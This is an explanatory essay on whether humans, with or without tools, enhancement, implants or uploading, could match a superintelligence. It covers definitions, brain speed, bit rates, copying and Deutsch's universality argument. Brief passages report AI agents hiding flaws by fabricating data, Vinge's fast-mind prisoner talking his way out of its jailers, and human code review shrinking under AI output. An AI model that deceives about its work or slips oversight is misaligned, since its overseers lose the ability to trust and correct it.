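# Whether humans can match a superintelligence, with or without augmentation and uploading

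## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, in most accounts a machine, that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains that matter. Many writers on advanced AI think no human brain could equal such a system. Others answer that people could use better tools, change their biology, connect their brains to computers, or give up the brain and run as software. The argument is about sixty years old, and much of it persists because the participants have different kinds of humans in mind and different standards for equaling a machine.

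The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence." His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) widened the definition to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online series of posts on the book, introduces the term with this later definition. A chess program does not meet it, however well it plays, because it can only play chess.

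The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets the bar higher still in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building such systems. He reserves "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He points out that no single person has this kind of intelligence, though a large group of the best experts would if they could be combined. He places superintelligence beyond that point, so by his definition, comparing one person with a superintelligence means comparing that person with something more capable than such a group.

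### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways in which a mind could outclass ours, and *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's post on that chapter, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence thinks as a human does, but much faster. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Each second of the jailers' time would give the prisoner more than eleven days to plan, and each day would give about 2,700 years. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would talk his way out.

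A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Leo and Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds Bostrom's condition that the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. One example would be a million copies of a capable engineer, organised well enough to design a new industry together. This form does best on work that can be divided into parts. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the limit with a search for a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

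A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks better in kind. The standard example of a difference in kind is the gap between people and other animals. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain one human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. He called greater speed alone "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds that are better than ours in kind. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) similarly argued in a Gresham College lecture that speed as such is hard to relate to any advance in intelligence, because enough parallel hardware can always supply more of it, while recognising patterns depends on a large memory with good indexing and retrieval.

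Bostrom holds that the forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually do what the others can, because any of them could build the others. A mind that was only faster, for example, could use its extra time to design a better one. A human who matched one form could therefore soon have to match another.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* discussed whether companies, states or humanity as a whole already count as collective superintelligences. One called present-day humanity clearly superintelligent relative to any individual. Bostrom avoids this problem by comparing collectives with the collectives that exist now. *Superintelligence 5* calls it strange that the threshold changes with the kind of entity. That is a fair objection, but the difficulty is easy to contain if we state whether the human side of a comparison is one person or many.

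### A short history of the dispute

The comparison began with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought human survival depended on building the machine early, so he did not mean this as a warning. He saw imagination as a human strength, and credited machines with speed and accuracy in routine calculation.

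Vinge dropped Good's assumption that the machine redesigns itself while humans stay the same. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, three of which involve people: large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent, and biology might improve the natural intellect. He called the network and interface routes Intelligence Amplification, and thought them very likely much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. The most he could hope for was that humans would become their own successors. He was less sure that this would be safe, since amplified people would keep the competitive instincts evolution gave them and might form a sinister elite. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005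 or after 2030.

Five years later, Vinge joined an argument on an internet mailing list about how wide the gap would be. The selected posts, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), open with Hal Finney describing a popular analogy in which posthumans are as far above people as people are above insects. If so, people could no more understand posthumans than insects could understand a city. Much of the pessimism about keeping up depends on this analogy, and people still use versions of it with other animals.

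The boldest counter-claim comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that by 2045 humans will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* quotes this prediction in order to dispute it. Bostrom is more cautious about the human routes. His 2014 book treats brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces and better organisations as possible paths to superintelligence alongside AI, but he is confident that synthetic minds can become much more intelligent than biological ones.

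Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting AI development, answer "No" on a page titled *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare the augmented human to a cyborg horse. They argue that nobody could have built a horse with 1908 technology that could compete with the Model T, Ford's first mass-market car. They allow that a cyborg horse could in principle keep pace with the fastest racing car, but they think nobody would build one before the racing car, or at around the same time, even with a head start of two to twenty years. They still want people to pursue augmentation, because smarter humans might find a way out of the danger.

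Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Kurzweil about which technology will mature first. They do not say that matching a machine is impossible in principle, and on that point the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. The horse analogy illustrates the argument but is not evidence about which technology will come first. It shows what would follow if human enhancement were to AI what horse-breeding was to engines. Whether that comparison holds is a question about biology, implants and computing that has to be answered case by case.

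### Five kinds of human

"No human could match it" can refer to at least five different beings.

The unaided human has an ordinary brain and no external aids, not even pencil and paper. The claim that no human brain could equal a superintelligence is literally about this human, the weakest candidate for a match. Hardly anyone does serious intellectual work without aids. A human with tools has the same brain plus notebooks, computers, libraries, colleagues and AI assistants. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any existing written intelligence test. Some philosophers go further and hold that tools remove the biological limit altogether.

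The remaining three involve working on the brain itself or replacing it. A biologically enhanced human has a brain that works better because of drugs, genes or some other biological change. An implanted human has a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, or stimulates it, to exchange information with a machine. An emulated human runs as a whole-brain emulation, with no biological brain in use. The emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as it would. "Uploading" means making an emulation of a specific person with the aim that the person continues in it.

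"Augmentation" often refers to any change that raises a person's cognitive ability while the biological brain stays in use. This includes tools, biological enhancement and implants, but not emulation, which changes the substrate, the physical material the mind runs on. An argument from the slowness of neurons therefore applies to everyone except the emulated human, while doubts about whether a copy is the same person as the original hardly arise for someone who only uses tools. The kinds can also be combined, since an enhanced person with an implant would presumably still use a computer. Advocates sometimes rely on the promise of one technology to make up for the present limits of another.

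### Four standards for a match

If a person needs a week to check a long engineering design and a system gets the same result in a minute, does the person match the system?

If the person can also do every other task the system can, they match it in *range*, which means being able to do the same things given any amount of time. They do not match it in *pace*. A week has 10,080 minutes, so a person who needs a week for what the system does in a minute is about ten thousand times slower, even if they never sleep. To match it in *cost*, the person would have to do the job as cheaply, so a week's wages could be no more than the price of a minute of computing. To match it in a *contest*, they would have to hold their own when their goals and the system's conflict. If the task were to design a weapon or a trading strategy, the system could revise the design thousands of times before the person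 had finished checking the first version. Unless something else favoured the human side, the person would match the system only in range.

A machine can also be faster and cheaper than humans but do worse work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared human workers with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents finished 88.3% faster and cost 90.4–96.2% less. But their work was worse, and they often hid its flaws by fabricating data or misusing advanced tools. AI has improved a great deal in the year since, so the study still illustrates how the standards can give different results, but it is a poor guide to the quality of current systems' work.

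Cost comparisons between humans and AI depend on the task and can change quickly. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model used so much computation on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI reasoning test that it would have needed around 10²⁰ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) to keep up with a competent human, who solves one in 10 to 100 seconds. He estimates that processing ordinary text at human speed takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times less. At the time, people were cheaper than AI for the puzzles but not for ordinary text. He also notes that efficiency gains reduce the computation needed. The original GPT-4 needed about 3×10¹⁵ FLOP/s to produce text at the pace of human thought, and a later model of comparable performance needed as little as a tenth of that.

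### Which standard answers which worry

People who ask whether humans can match a superintelligence usually have a specific worry, and what counts as a match depends on that worry.

If the worry is whether anybody could understand what a superintelligence is doing, range comes first, because somebody who can follow all of its reasoning in a year is in a different position from somebody who never could. Pace also matters for supervision, since understanding that arrives after the decision is of limited use. Software companies already have this problem with systems far short of superintelligence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of proposed code changes reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The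 company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review, as the human reviewers did not get faster. Changes written by AI were about 56% larger and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

The reviewers ran out of hours, and nothing in those figures suggests that they were unable to understand the code. Quality did not obviously collapse either, since developers withdrew more faulty changes than before, but withdrawals grew more slowly than the total number of changes. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the profession has split over how to respond. One camp regards human review as the bottleneck that keeps teams from benefiting from AI, and the software firm StrongDM forbids human review in its instructions to its agents. The other camp wants a person accountable at every step. Both camps assume that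 people cannot work as fast as the machines.

For earning a living, whether humans match a machine depends mostly on cost. An employer who can get the same result from either has little reason to care that a person could eventually have produced it too. At the prices in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, a job that cost a dollar with a human worker cost between four and ten cents with an agent. People stayed employable in that comparison because their work was better. Being able to do the same range of tasks as a machine therefore protects a person's wage only while the machine does worse work or buyers will pay extra for a human.

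Ability is only one of the things that determine whether humans can resist a machine that acts against their interests. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster and essayist Patel (2026) objects to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, because that definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. In his view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, much more than from individual brilliance. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and thinks this is a better model than a single AI outthinking the world.

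Numbers, resources and position can therefore beat talent. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, observe that the chess program Stockfish will steer any game against a human towards checkmate whatever the human tries, "short of turning Stockfish off". A weak player who controls the off switch would lose every game, but that position would keep them safe from the program.

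Patel's argument is a good reason not to infer defeat from lower intelligence alone, but it does not show that the other factors will stay on the human side. Numbers seem likely to favor the machines, since software can multiply in proportion to the available computing power. One reader replied to Patel that thousands of near-identical copies with common goals would have the advantage of numbers and cooperation that he describes. Aguirre lists similar advantages: machines do not tire, copies keep the expertise of the original, and separate systems can merge what they have learned. People could also lose their advantage of position, because they can give away authority that rests on trust and may well give it to whichever system does the work best.

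### If intelligence is not one scale

All of this assumes that minds can be ranked. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in a well-known essay that they can't, because intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. The computer scientist Ed Felten answered him with a baseball example in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing center field takes several different skills, including running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major league center fielder is vastly better at the position than Felten because they are all better than him at each of those skills.

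Felten's reply amounts to what mathematicians call dominance. If two minds have scores *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ on *n* separate abilities, the first dominates the second when *a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every *i*, with strict inequality for at least one. Nobody has to decide how many units of musical talent equal one of algebra. Many pairs can't be ranked this way because each mind is better at something, and Felten thought people and machines had been in that state for years and might remain in it for quite a while. Bostrom's definition requires slightly less than dominance, since "virtually all" domains leaves room for a few in which humans stay ahead.

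Most people who expect superintelligence concede Kelly's premise that intelligence is not a single quantity. Aguirre says that there is no "human level" to reach, because people differ so much from one another and AI will be far above them at some things and well below them at others. Yudkowsky and Soares agree in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, but add that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and humans have still far surpassed chimpanzees. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* cites a parody, "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", which argues that no machine could be larger than a human because largeness might mean height, volume or weight, even though a container ship is larger by all three measures.

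A commenter on Felten's post raised a harder version of the objection, arguing that everybody knows what a center fielder's component skills are and how to measure them, but nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* similarly objects that Bostrom moves between three conceptions of intelligence, including an ability to perform most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measurable along one dimension. The complaint is fair, and it weakens arguments that need intelligence to be a single dimension, but arguments about tasks don't need that assumption.

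Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into prediction and steering. This gives one way to compare minds without listing their components. Predictions can be scored objectively by taking the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If one forecaster gives rain a 90% chance and another 60%, and it rains, they score about −0.11 and −0.51 (in natural logarithms). If it stays dry, they score −2.30 and −0.92, so the overconfident forecaster is penalized more than the cautious one. Their total scores over many forecasts can be used to rank them, whether they run on neurons or chips. Steering, which means bringing about the outcomes one wants, has no universal score, because two skilled minds may want different things. Two opposing generals, for example, can be equally good. Each general's skill shows in whether he gets what he wants,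 which requires a contest when their aims are incompatible.

The comparison therefore has to be made task by task, and each of the four standards applies to one task at a time anyway. Calling a machine "a thousand times smarter" has no clear meaning unless it refers to speed, numbers or some other countable quantity. It also doesn't make sense to speak of a single day on which machines overtake people. Felten expects them to pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions.

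The AI researcher François Chollet regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so that improving it is like making a ball rounder, with only marginal gains past a certain point. Towell quotes this view in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and mostly rejects it. If Chollet is right, there may be little room for quality superintelligence, but only if human brains are already close to the bound, which he would have to establish separately. A bound on quality also wouldn't limit how quickly or cheaply a machine could work, since one with exactly a human's conversion ratio could still do a week's work in a minute.

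## What limits does a biological brain work under?

Brains and computers both process information by passing signals between many simple parts, so we can compare them part by part. In the table below, the peak firing rate and nerve speed are from Bostrom's 2014 book. The brain's volume, average firing rate and lower power figure are from Hofman's *Evolution of the human brain* (2014), a review of how primate brains change as they get larger. The other power figures and the operations figures are from Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a preprint on how much computing a given energy supply could support. The working-memory figure is the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate, which *Artificial Stupidity* cites.

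| Property | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of the basic parts | Neurons peak at about 200 spikes a second and average fewer than 10 | A few billion clock ticks a second |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 meters a second | About 200 million meters a second in cable or fiber |
| Size | About 1,400 cubic centimeters | As large as the building |
| Power | 15 to 20 watts | About 2,000 watts for one 2026 AI chip |
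| Operations | Estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5×10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the same chip, at its low-precision peak |
| Working memory | About seven items | Hundreds of gigabytes on one AI chip |
| Learning time | About 20 years to raise and school an adult | Months to train a large model, minutes or hours to copy it |
| Copying, pausing, editing | None of these | All of these |

Some of these rows compare unlike things. An item in working memory can be a single digit or a whole familiar idea, so seven items do not convert into bytes. The first row misleads people most often.

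### A tick is not a thought

A processor running at 3 billion ticks a second is 15 million times faster than a neuron firing 200 times a second. But each tick completes only a tiny step, such as adding two numbers, so the machine does not necessarily think 15 million times faster.

The brain gets a lot done in each step. According to *Artificial Stupidity*, the brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image. A neuron at its peak rate can fire about 20 times in that time, so the brain must get from light on the retina to a recognized object in about 20 successive steps, which is only possible if huge numbers of neurons work at the same time. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) describes how the retina sends a million signals in parallel to about 10,000 modules in the visual cortex, each of which has around 100,000 neurons and handles its own small patch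 of the scene.

Computers also spend many of their clock ticks waiting for data. *On the Role of Speed in Technological and Biological Information Transfer* (Végh and Berki, 2022) points out that no computer, living or electronic, can work faster than signals travel between its parts. Even light travels only 10 centimeters during one tick of a 3-gigahertz clock, so data from the far side of a large machine takes many ticks to arrive. Conventional computers make this worse by keeping memory and processing apart, whereas brains combine them (Cook, 2026, *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*). The AI agents in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* were eight or nine times as fast as people, which is a large advantage but far less than 15 million times.

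Faster signals allow electronic systems to be much larger than biological ones. If every part of a system must be able to signal any other part and get an answer within 10 milliseconds, a system with nerves that conduct at 120 meters a second can be at most 60 centimeters across. With electronic signals, it could be 1,000 kilometers across.

### How many operations a brain performs

Estimates of the brain's computing power usually start from its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain has about 10¹⁴ of them. If each carries a few spikes a second, the brain handles a few hundred trillion synaptic events every second. Counting each event as a few arithmetic operations gives roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

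*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known careful attempt to answer that question. His estimates based on the brain's mechanisms range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. The software condition matters because nobody knows how to write a program that uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that well.

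Such ranges are wide, Sharma explains, because estimates count different processes. Counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives a low figure. The figure rises by orders of magnitude when estimates also include the processing inside each neuron's branches, and then the slower effects of chemical signals and of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Some of the brain's work may also happen outside synapses. Cook lists evidence that memories outlast the synapses that supposedly store them. Fly larvae that have learned to avoid an odor, for example, still avoid it as adults, although the relevant connections break down during metamorphosis. Cook proposes that the cell nucleus stores memories, but acknowledges that this is speculative. If he is right, counting synapses leaves out part of what the brain does.

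Even so, raw operations do not look like the brain's weak point. At Sharma's central value of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, one brain is within a factor of five of a top AI chip running at its peak. He estimates that all the world's data centers had between 1.8×10²¹ and 1.1×10²² FLOP/s of computing suited to AI in 2024. Eight billion brains at his central value would have 8×10²⁵ FLOP/s, roughly 7,000 to 44,000 times as much. If total operations decided the matter, people would have little to fear for some time. But people can't pool their brains' operations, because each brain works separately and can pass only a little information to others.

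### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimated the information rate of human behavior in bits per second, using only published measurements from almost a century of research. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A person's rate depends on how many different actions they could have performed in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task.

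Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that makes 10 characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to carry five or six bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and each character carries only about one bit of new information:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

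Typists rely on the predictability of ordinary text and slow down sharply when typing random letters. How hard they press a key does not change the text, so it does not count toward their output.

Meister told the neuroscience news site The Transmitter that the hands and the voice are not a tight bottleneck, because information enters the mind at about the same rate as it leaves. Zheng and Meister cite people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. These competitors study the cube first and then solve it without looking, so their perception can be timed separately. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion at memorizing shuffled cards managed about 18 bits per second, and the record for memorizing binary digits is equivalent to about 5.

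These results fit earlier research. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Hick found in 1952 that the time people need to choose grows with the logarithm of the number of options, which implies a constant rate in bits per second. Fitts later found a roughly constant rate for aimed movements. In a recent test, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using an ordinary mouse reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second.

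A person transmits about 10 bits per second, but the senses take in far more. Each of the 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, which adds up to about 1.6 billion bits per second. The brain therefore uses about one bit in every hundred million it receives, a ratio that Zheng and Meister call perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. An average neuron in the cortex transmits about as much as the whole person.

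Zheng and Meister also show that parallel processing, which makes up for slow neurons in vision, seems to stop where deliberate thought begins. People who have to do two tasks at once finish processing one before they start the other. Even chess grandmasters consider one line of play at a time, although considering many at once would be an obvious advantage. A shortage of neurons does not explain this. Simulated circuits make simple decisions with 2,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains. Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain evolved to steer one body through one place, and that abstract thought goes one step at a time as a result. They do not claim to know how the brain imposes that limit.

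### What ten bits leaves out

The figure of about 10 bits per second is a loose summary of the data. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 to 50, with reading at 28 to 45 and object recognition at 30 to 50. Speech is listed at 13 in one calculation and 39 in another, so the method affects the result. These differences barely change a hundred-million-fold gap, but they make 10 a poor figure to quote as a precise human speed limit.

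The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected more broadly in The New York Times (2024) that the measure omits the unconscious signals that keep a person upright or help someone recover from a trip. With those included, he expected a "vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing the positions of 14 groups of joints, with 10 possible positions each, 10 times a second, takes about 465 bits per second. That calculation assumes that the joints move independently, which they do not. Sauerbrei found the argument for the lower rate convincing for conscious tasks, which are the ones at issue when people compare themselves with a superintelligence.

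Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the measurements but argues that they capture the slowest and most compressed layer of what people do. Someone turning a face of a Rubik's cube makes one small choice, which trained reflexes, the fingers and the cube's mechanism convert into a complicated movement. Speech works similarly, since a few words can call up a great deal that both speakers already know. He also points out that all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they do not rule out a faster stream of thought inside. Whether one exists is an open question that matters a good deal for brain implants.

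Throughput also doesn't measure how good a choice is. A chess program that picks one of 32 legal moves every second has a throughput of five bits per second, half that of a typist, even if it examines millions of positions before each move and never loses. A mathematician who spends ten years deciding whether a conjecture is true reports one bit at the end. Ten bits per second limits how fast people can take in information and act on it, so it matters directly for whether they can match a superintelligence in pace, and hardly at all for whether they can match it in range. The difference in pace already matters in the strategy game StarCraft, where professional players reach about 10 bits per second. According to Zheng and Meister, tournaments admit machines only if their rate of actions is slowed to one that people can sustain.

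### Why a bigger brain would not help much

Evolution once tripled the size of the brain, but Hofman thinks another tripling would not do as much, because of the wiring.

In a network where every unit connects directly to every other, *U* units need *U*(*U* − 1) connections, counting each direction separately. Ten units need 90 and a hundred need 9,900. No large brain can support that many, so as brains grow, each part connects directly to a smaller share of the rest. Even so, wiring takes up a growing share of the brain. White matter, the long fibers between regions, makes up 9% of the brain in the pygmy marmoset and about 35% in humans. Hofman's model predicts about half in a primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimeters. Signals also take longer to travel along longer fibers. Thicker fibers conduct faster, but they take up more room, which pushes everything else further apart.

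Hofman estimates that enlarging the human brain would bring diminishing returns beyond about 3,500 cubic centimeters, two to three times its present volume. Past that size, in his model, the cortex and its wiring grow at the expense of the structures underneath, and at about 8,750 cubic centimeters they would fill the whole brain. He also reports a separate model by Cochrane and colleagues, in which processing ability peaks at about twice the present volume and the human brain is already within 20 to 30% of that peak. Cooling and blood supply would probably not limit growth until the brain was at least ten times its present size.

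Both results are extrapolations, and Hofman's deserves some caution. His critical size is the volume at which the parts beneath the cortex are largest, and he treats this geometric peak as a sign of maximum processing capacity. Nobody has tested a primate brain anywhere near that size. He assumes the basic design stays the same but concedes that new structures or more specialized regions could evolve. So the argument shows that scaling up the existing design would yield little, which is a weaker conclusion than his claim that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. It also doesn't count against improving a brain at its present size.

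### Copying and pooling

Brains have disadvantages beyond slow signals and limited skull space. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) sorts the advantages of a digital mind into four groups: faster hardware, the ability to improve itself, better cooperation, and freedom from human handicaps, such as biases that evolved for social life. Bostrom's 2014 book has a similar list that includes reliability, expandable memory, and software that can be edited and copied.

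Several of these differences exist because a program is a file. Its owner can save it before a risky change and restore it if the change goes wrong. They can also compare two versions side by side, or pause one for a year and resume where it stopped. A person who tries a new drug or a new way of thinking has no saved version to return to. An expert surgeon's skill can't be copied before she dies, so the next surgeon has to start from medical school.

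The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has particularly emphasized copying since 2023. A neural network's knowledge lies in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. Suppose a thousand copies of one network each train on different material. Each copy calculates an adjustment to every weight, and the system averages these adjustments and applies the result to every copy. Each copy has then learned from all the material, although it processed only a thousandth of it. Developers already train large models this way.

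People can't copy connection strengths from one brain to another, because no two brains are wired the same way and one person's connection strengths would be meaningless in another's head. They have to use language instead. By Zheng and Meister's figures, a 20-word sentence carries about 100 bits and takes seven or eight seconds to say. One copy of a neural network with a trillion 16-bit weights can pass on 16 trillion bits in a single exchange. A person would have to talk nonstop for nearly 40,000 years to convey that much.

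That comparison overstates the machine's advantage. Much of what copies exchange is redundant, and a sentence conveys more than its 100 bits suggest when the listener already knows the subject. Pooling also works only among copies of the same network, which share mistakes as readily as discoveries. But even if only a millionth of an exchange were useful, a human speaker would still need two weeks to pass it on. Faster sharing seems the hardest digital advantage for a biological brain to offset, because it does not depend on how intelligent either side is.

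### Where the brain is ahead

Hinton links the brain's low energy use to the fact that it can't be copied. Digital copies behave identically only because their hardware uses a lot of power to be exact. Brains work with parts that vary, so they need little power but are impossible to copy. Evolution also seems to have favored saving energy. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* supports the principle that neurons in the central nervous system usually maximize bits per joule, while some neurons at the senses and muscles have to maximize bits per second. The brain may therefore be slow partly because it evolved to save energy.

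Sharma assumes that current AI hardware, under real working conditions, performs about 10¹² operations per joule. At that rate, matching his central estimate of one brain's computing power would take 10,000 watts, or 500 times what the brain uses. A 300-megawatt data center would supply the raw operations of about 30,000 brains, which together run on 600 kilowatts. The brain's advantage per joule ranges from 50-fold to 5,000-fold, depending on which estimate of its computing power one uses.

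The brain runs on only 20 watts, but that efficiency doesn't make human labor correspondingly cheap, because wages also have to cover a worker's food, rent and time asleep. The agents in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* were far cheaper than human workers, even though their hardware is less energy-efficient than a brain.

The brain also learns from far fewer examples than a language model does. Someone who listened to speech at 160 words a minute, day and night, for a hundred years would hear about 8.4 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, which is over a thousand times as much language. Yet children speak fluently within a few years. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who absorbed 10 bits per second for a century without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes, and that the genome could add at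 most 0.8 gigabytes more.

How efficiently the brain learns depends on which input is counted. The senses deliver 4 gigabytes in about half a minute, so a child who has learned to talk has also had an enormous amount of raw experience. Zheng and Meister argue that almost none of it is kept, and that no one has made a convincing case for a hidden channel that stores more. On their figures, the brain learns extremely efficiently. If they have underestimated what people absorb without noticing, its advantage is smaller. Either way, learning from few examples matters most where examples are scarce, as with a new disease or an unfamiliar negotiation, because elsewhere a system that needs a thousand times as much data can get it.

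### A thousand times faster

A mind that thought like a human but ran a thousand times faster would do a year of thinking in 8.8 hours, and a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year. A colleague who left it a problem in the evening could have a year's work by morning.

A living brain has no obvious way to speed up like this. Jiang describes how mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while the frequencies of their main rhythms hardly changed. He cites one suggestion that muscles determine these frequencies, since they work in much the same way in all mammals and the brain has to stay in time with them. A software mind would have no muscles to coordinate with, but an emulation at that speed would need far more computing power than one running in real time.

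A fast mind's surroundings would not speed up with it. If the mind ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, a cell culture that takes a day to grow would seem to take about two years and nine months. The mind could use nearly all of its extra time in mathematics or programming, but in biology or politics it would spend much of that time waiting for cells to grow or people to act.

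## Are there thoughts a machine could have that no human could?

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, is the best-known defender of the view that people can reach every idea a superintelligence can, even if more slowly. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he called people "universal explainers" who can understand anything that has an explanation. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch 2019) applied this to AI and rejected the idea that machines could ever be as far above people as people are above insects. If he is right, a superintelligence could think faster and more cheaply than we do, but it could never have an idea we were incapable of grasping.

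### Deutsch's argument, step by step

His reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other computer, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a computer of this kind.
4. A human brain can therefore think anything a machine can, unless it runs out of time or memory.
5. Technology can give people as much speed and memory as the machine has.

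The claim that thinking is computation is based on physics. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch argued that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object in as much detail as we like. The brain is a physical object, so a computer could in principle do whatever the brain does when it thinks.

That principle shows that computers can do what brains do. Deutsch also needs the reverse, and for this he relies on universal sets of operations, which can be very small. The logical operation NAND is enough by itself. It returns "false" only if its two inputs are both true, and engineers can build all the logic of a digital computer out of it. A child can learn the rule in a minute, so a person with enough paper could work through any program, one NAND at a time. This ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough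 time and memory, is called computational universality.

No real device is fully universal, because none has unlimited memory. Deutsch told Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that his own computer differs from the ideal only in that its memory is finite and it will eventually break down. People have the same two limits but reach them much sooner. Someone who can keep about seven items in mind would lose track of all but the smallest programs, so the argument applies only to people who have at least a pencil and paper.

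Deutsch also relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's claim that people create explanations by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. He thinks every thinker, biological or artificial, must do this in fundamentally the same way, so a machine could not have a higher kind of understanding. In his book, he argues that if a superior mind merely has more speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they already do with paper. If someone claims that it has something no amount of speed and memory could provide, he regards that as an appeal to the supernatural.

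### Running a program without understanding it

The weakest point is the inference that anyone who can run any program can think any thought. People often follow a procedure correctly without understanding it. In a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. He follows the rules and writes answers that a Chinese speaker outside finds fluent, but he has no idea what they mean.

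Many philosophers reject Searle's conclusion that computers can't understand anything, often replying that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. But this reply doesn't help Deutsch. If a person worked through a superintelligence's program by hand, the whole system might have the thought, while the person would only be carrying out the program's steps.

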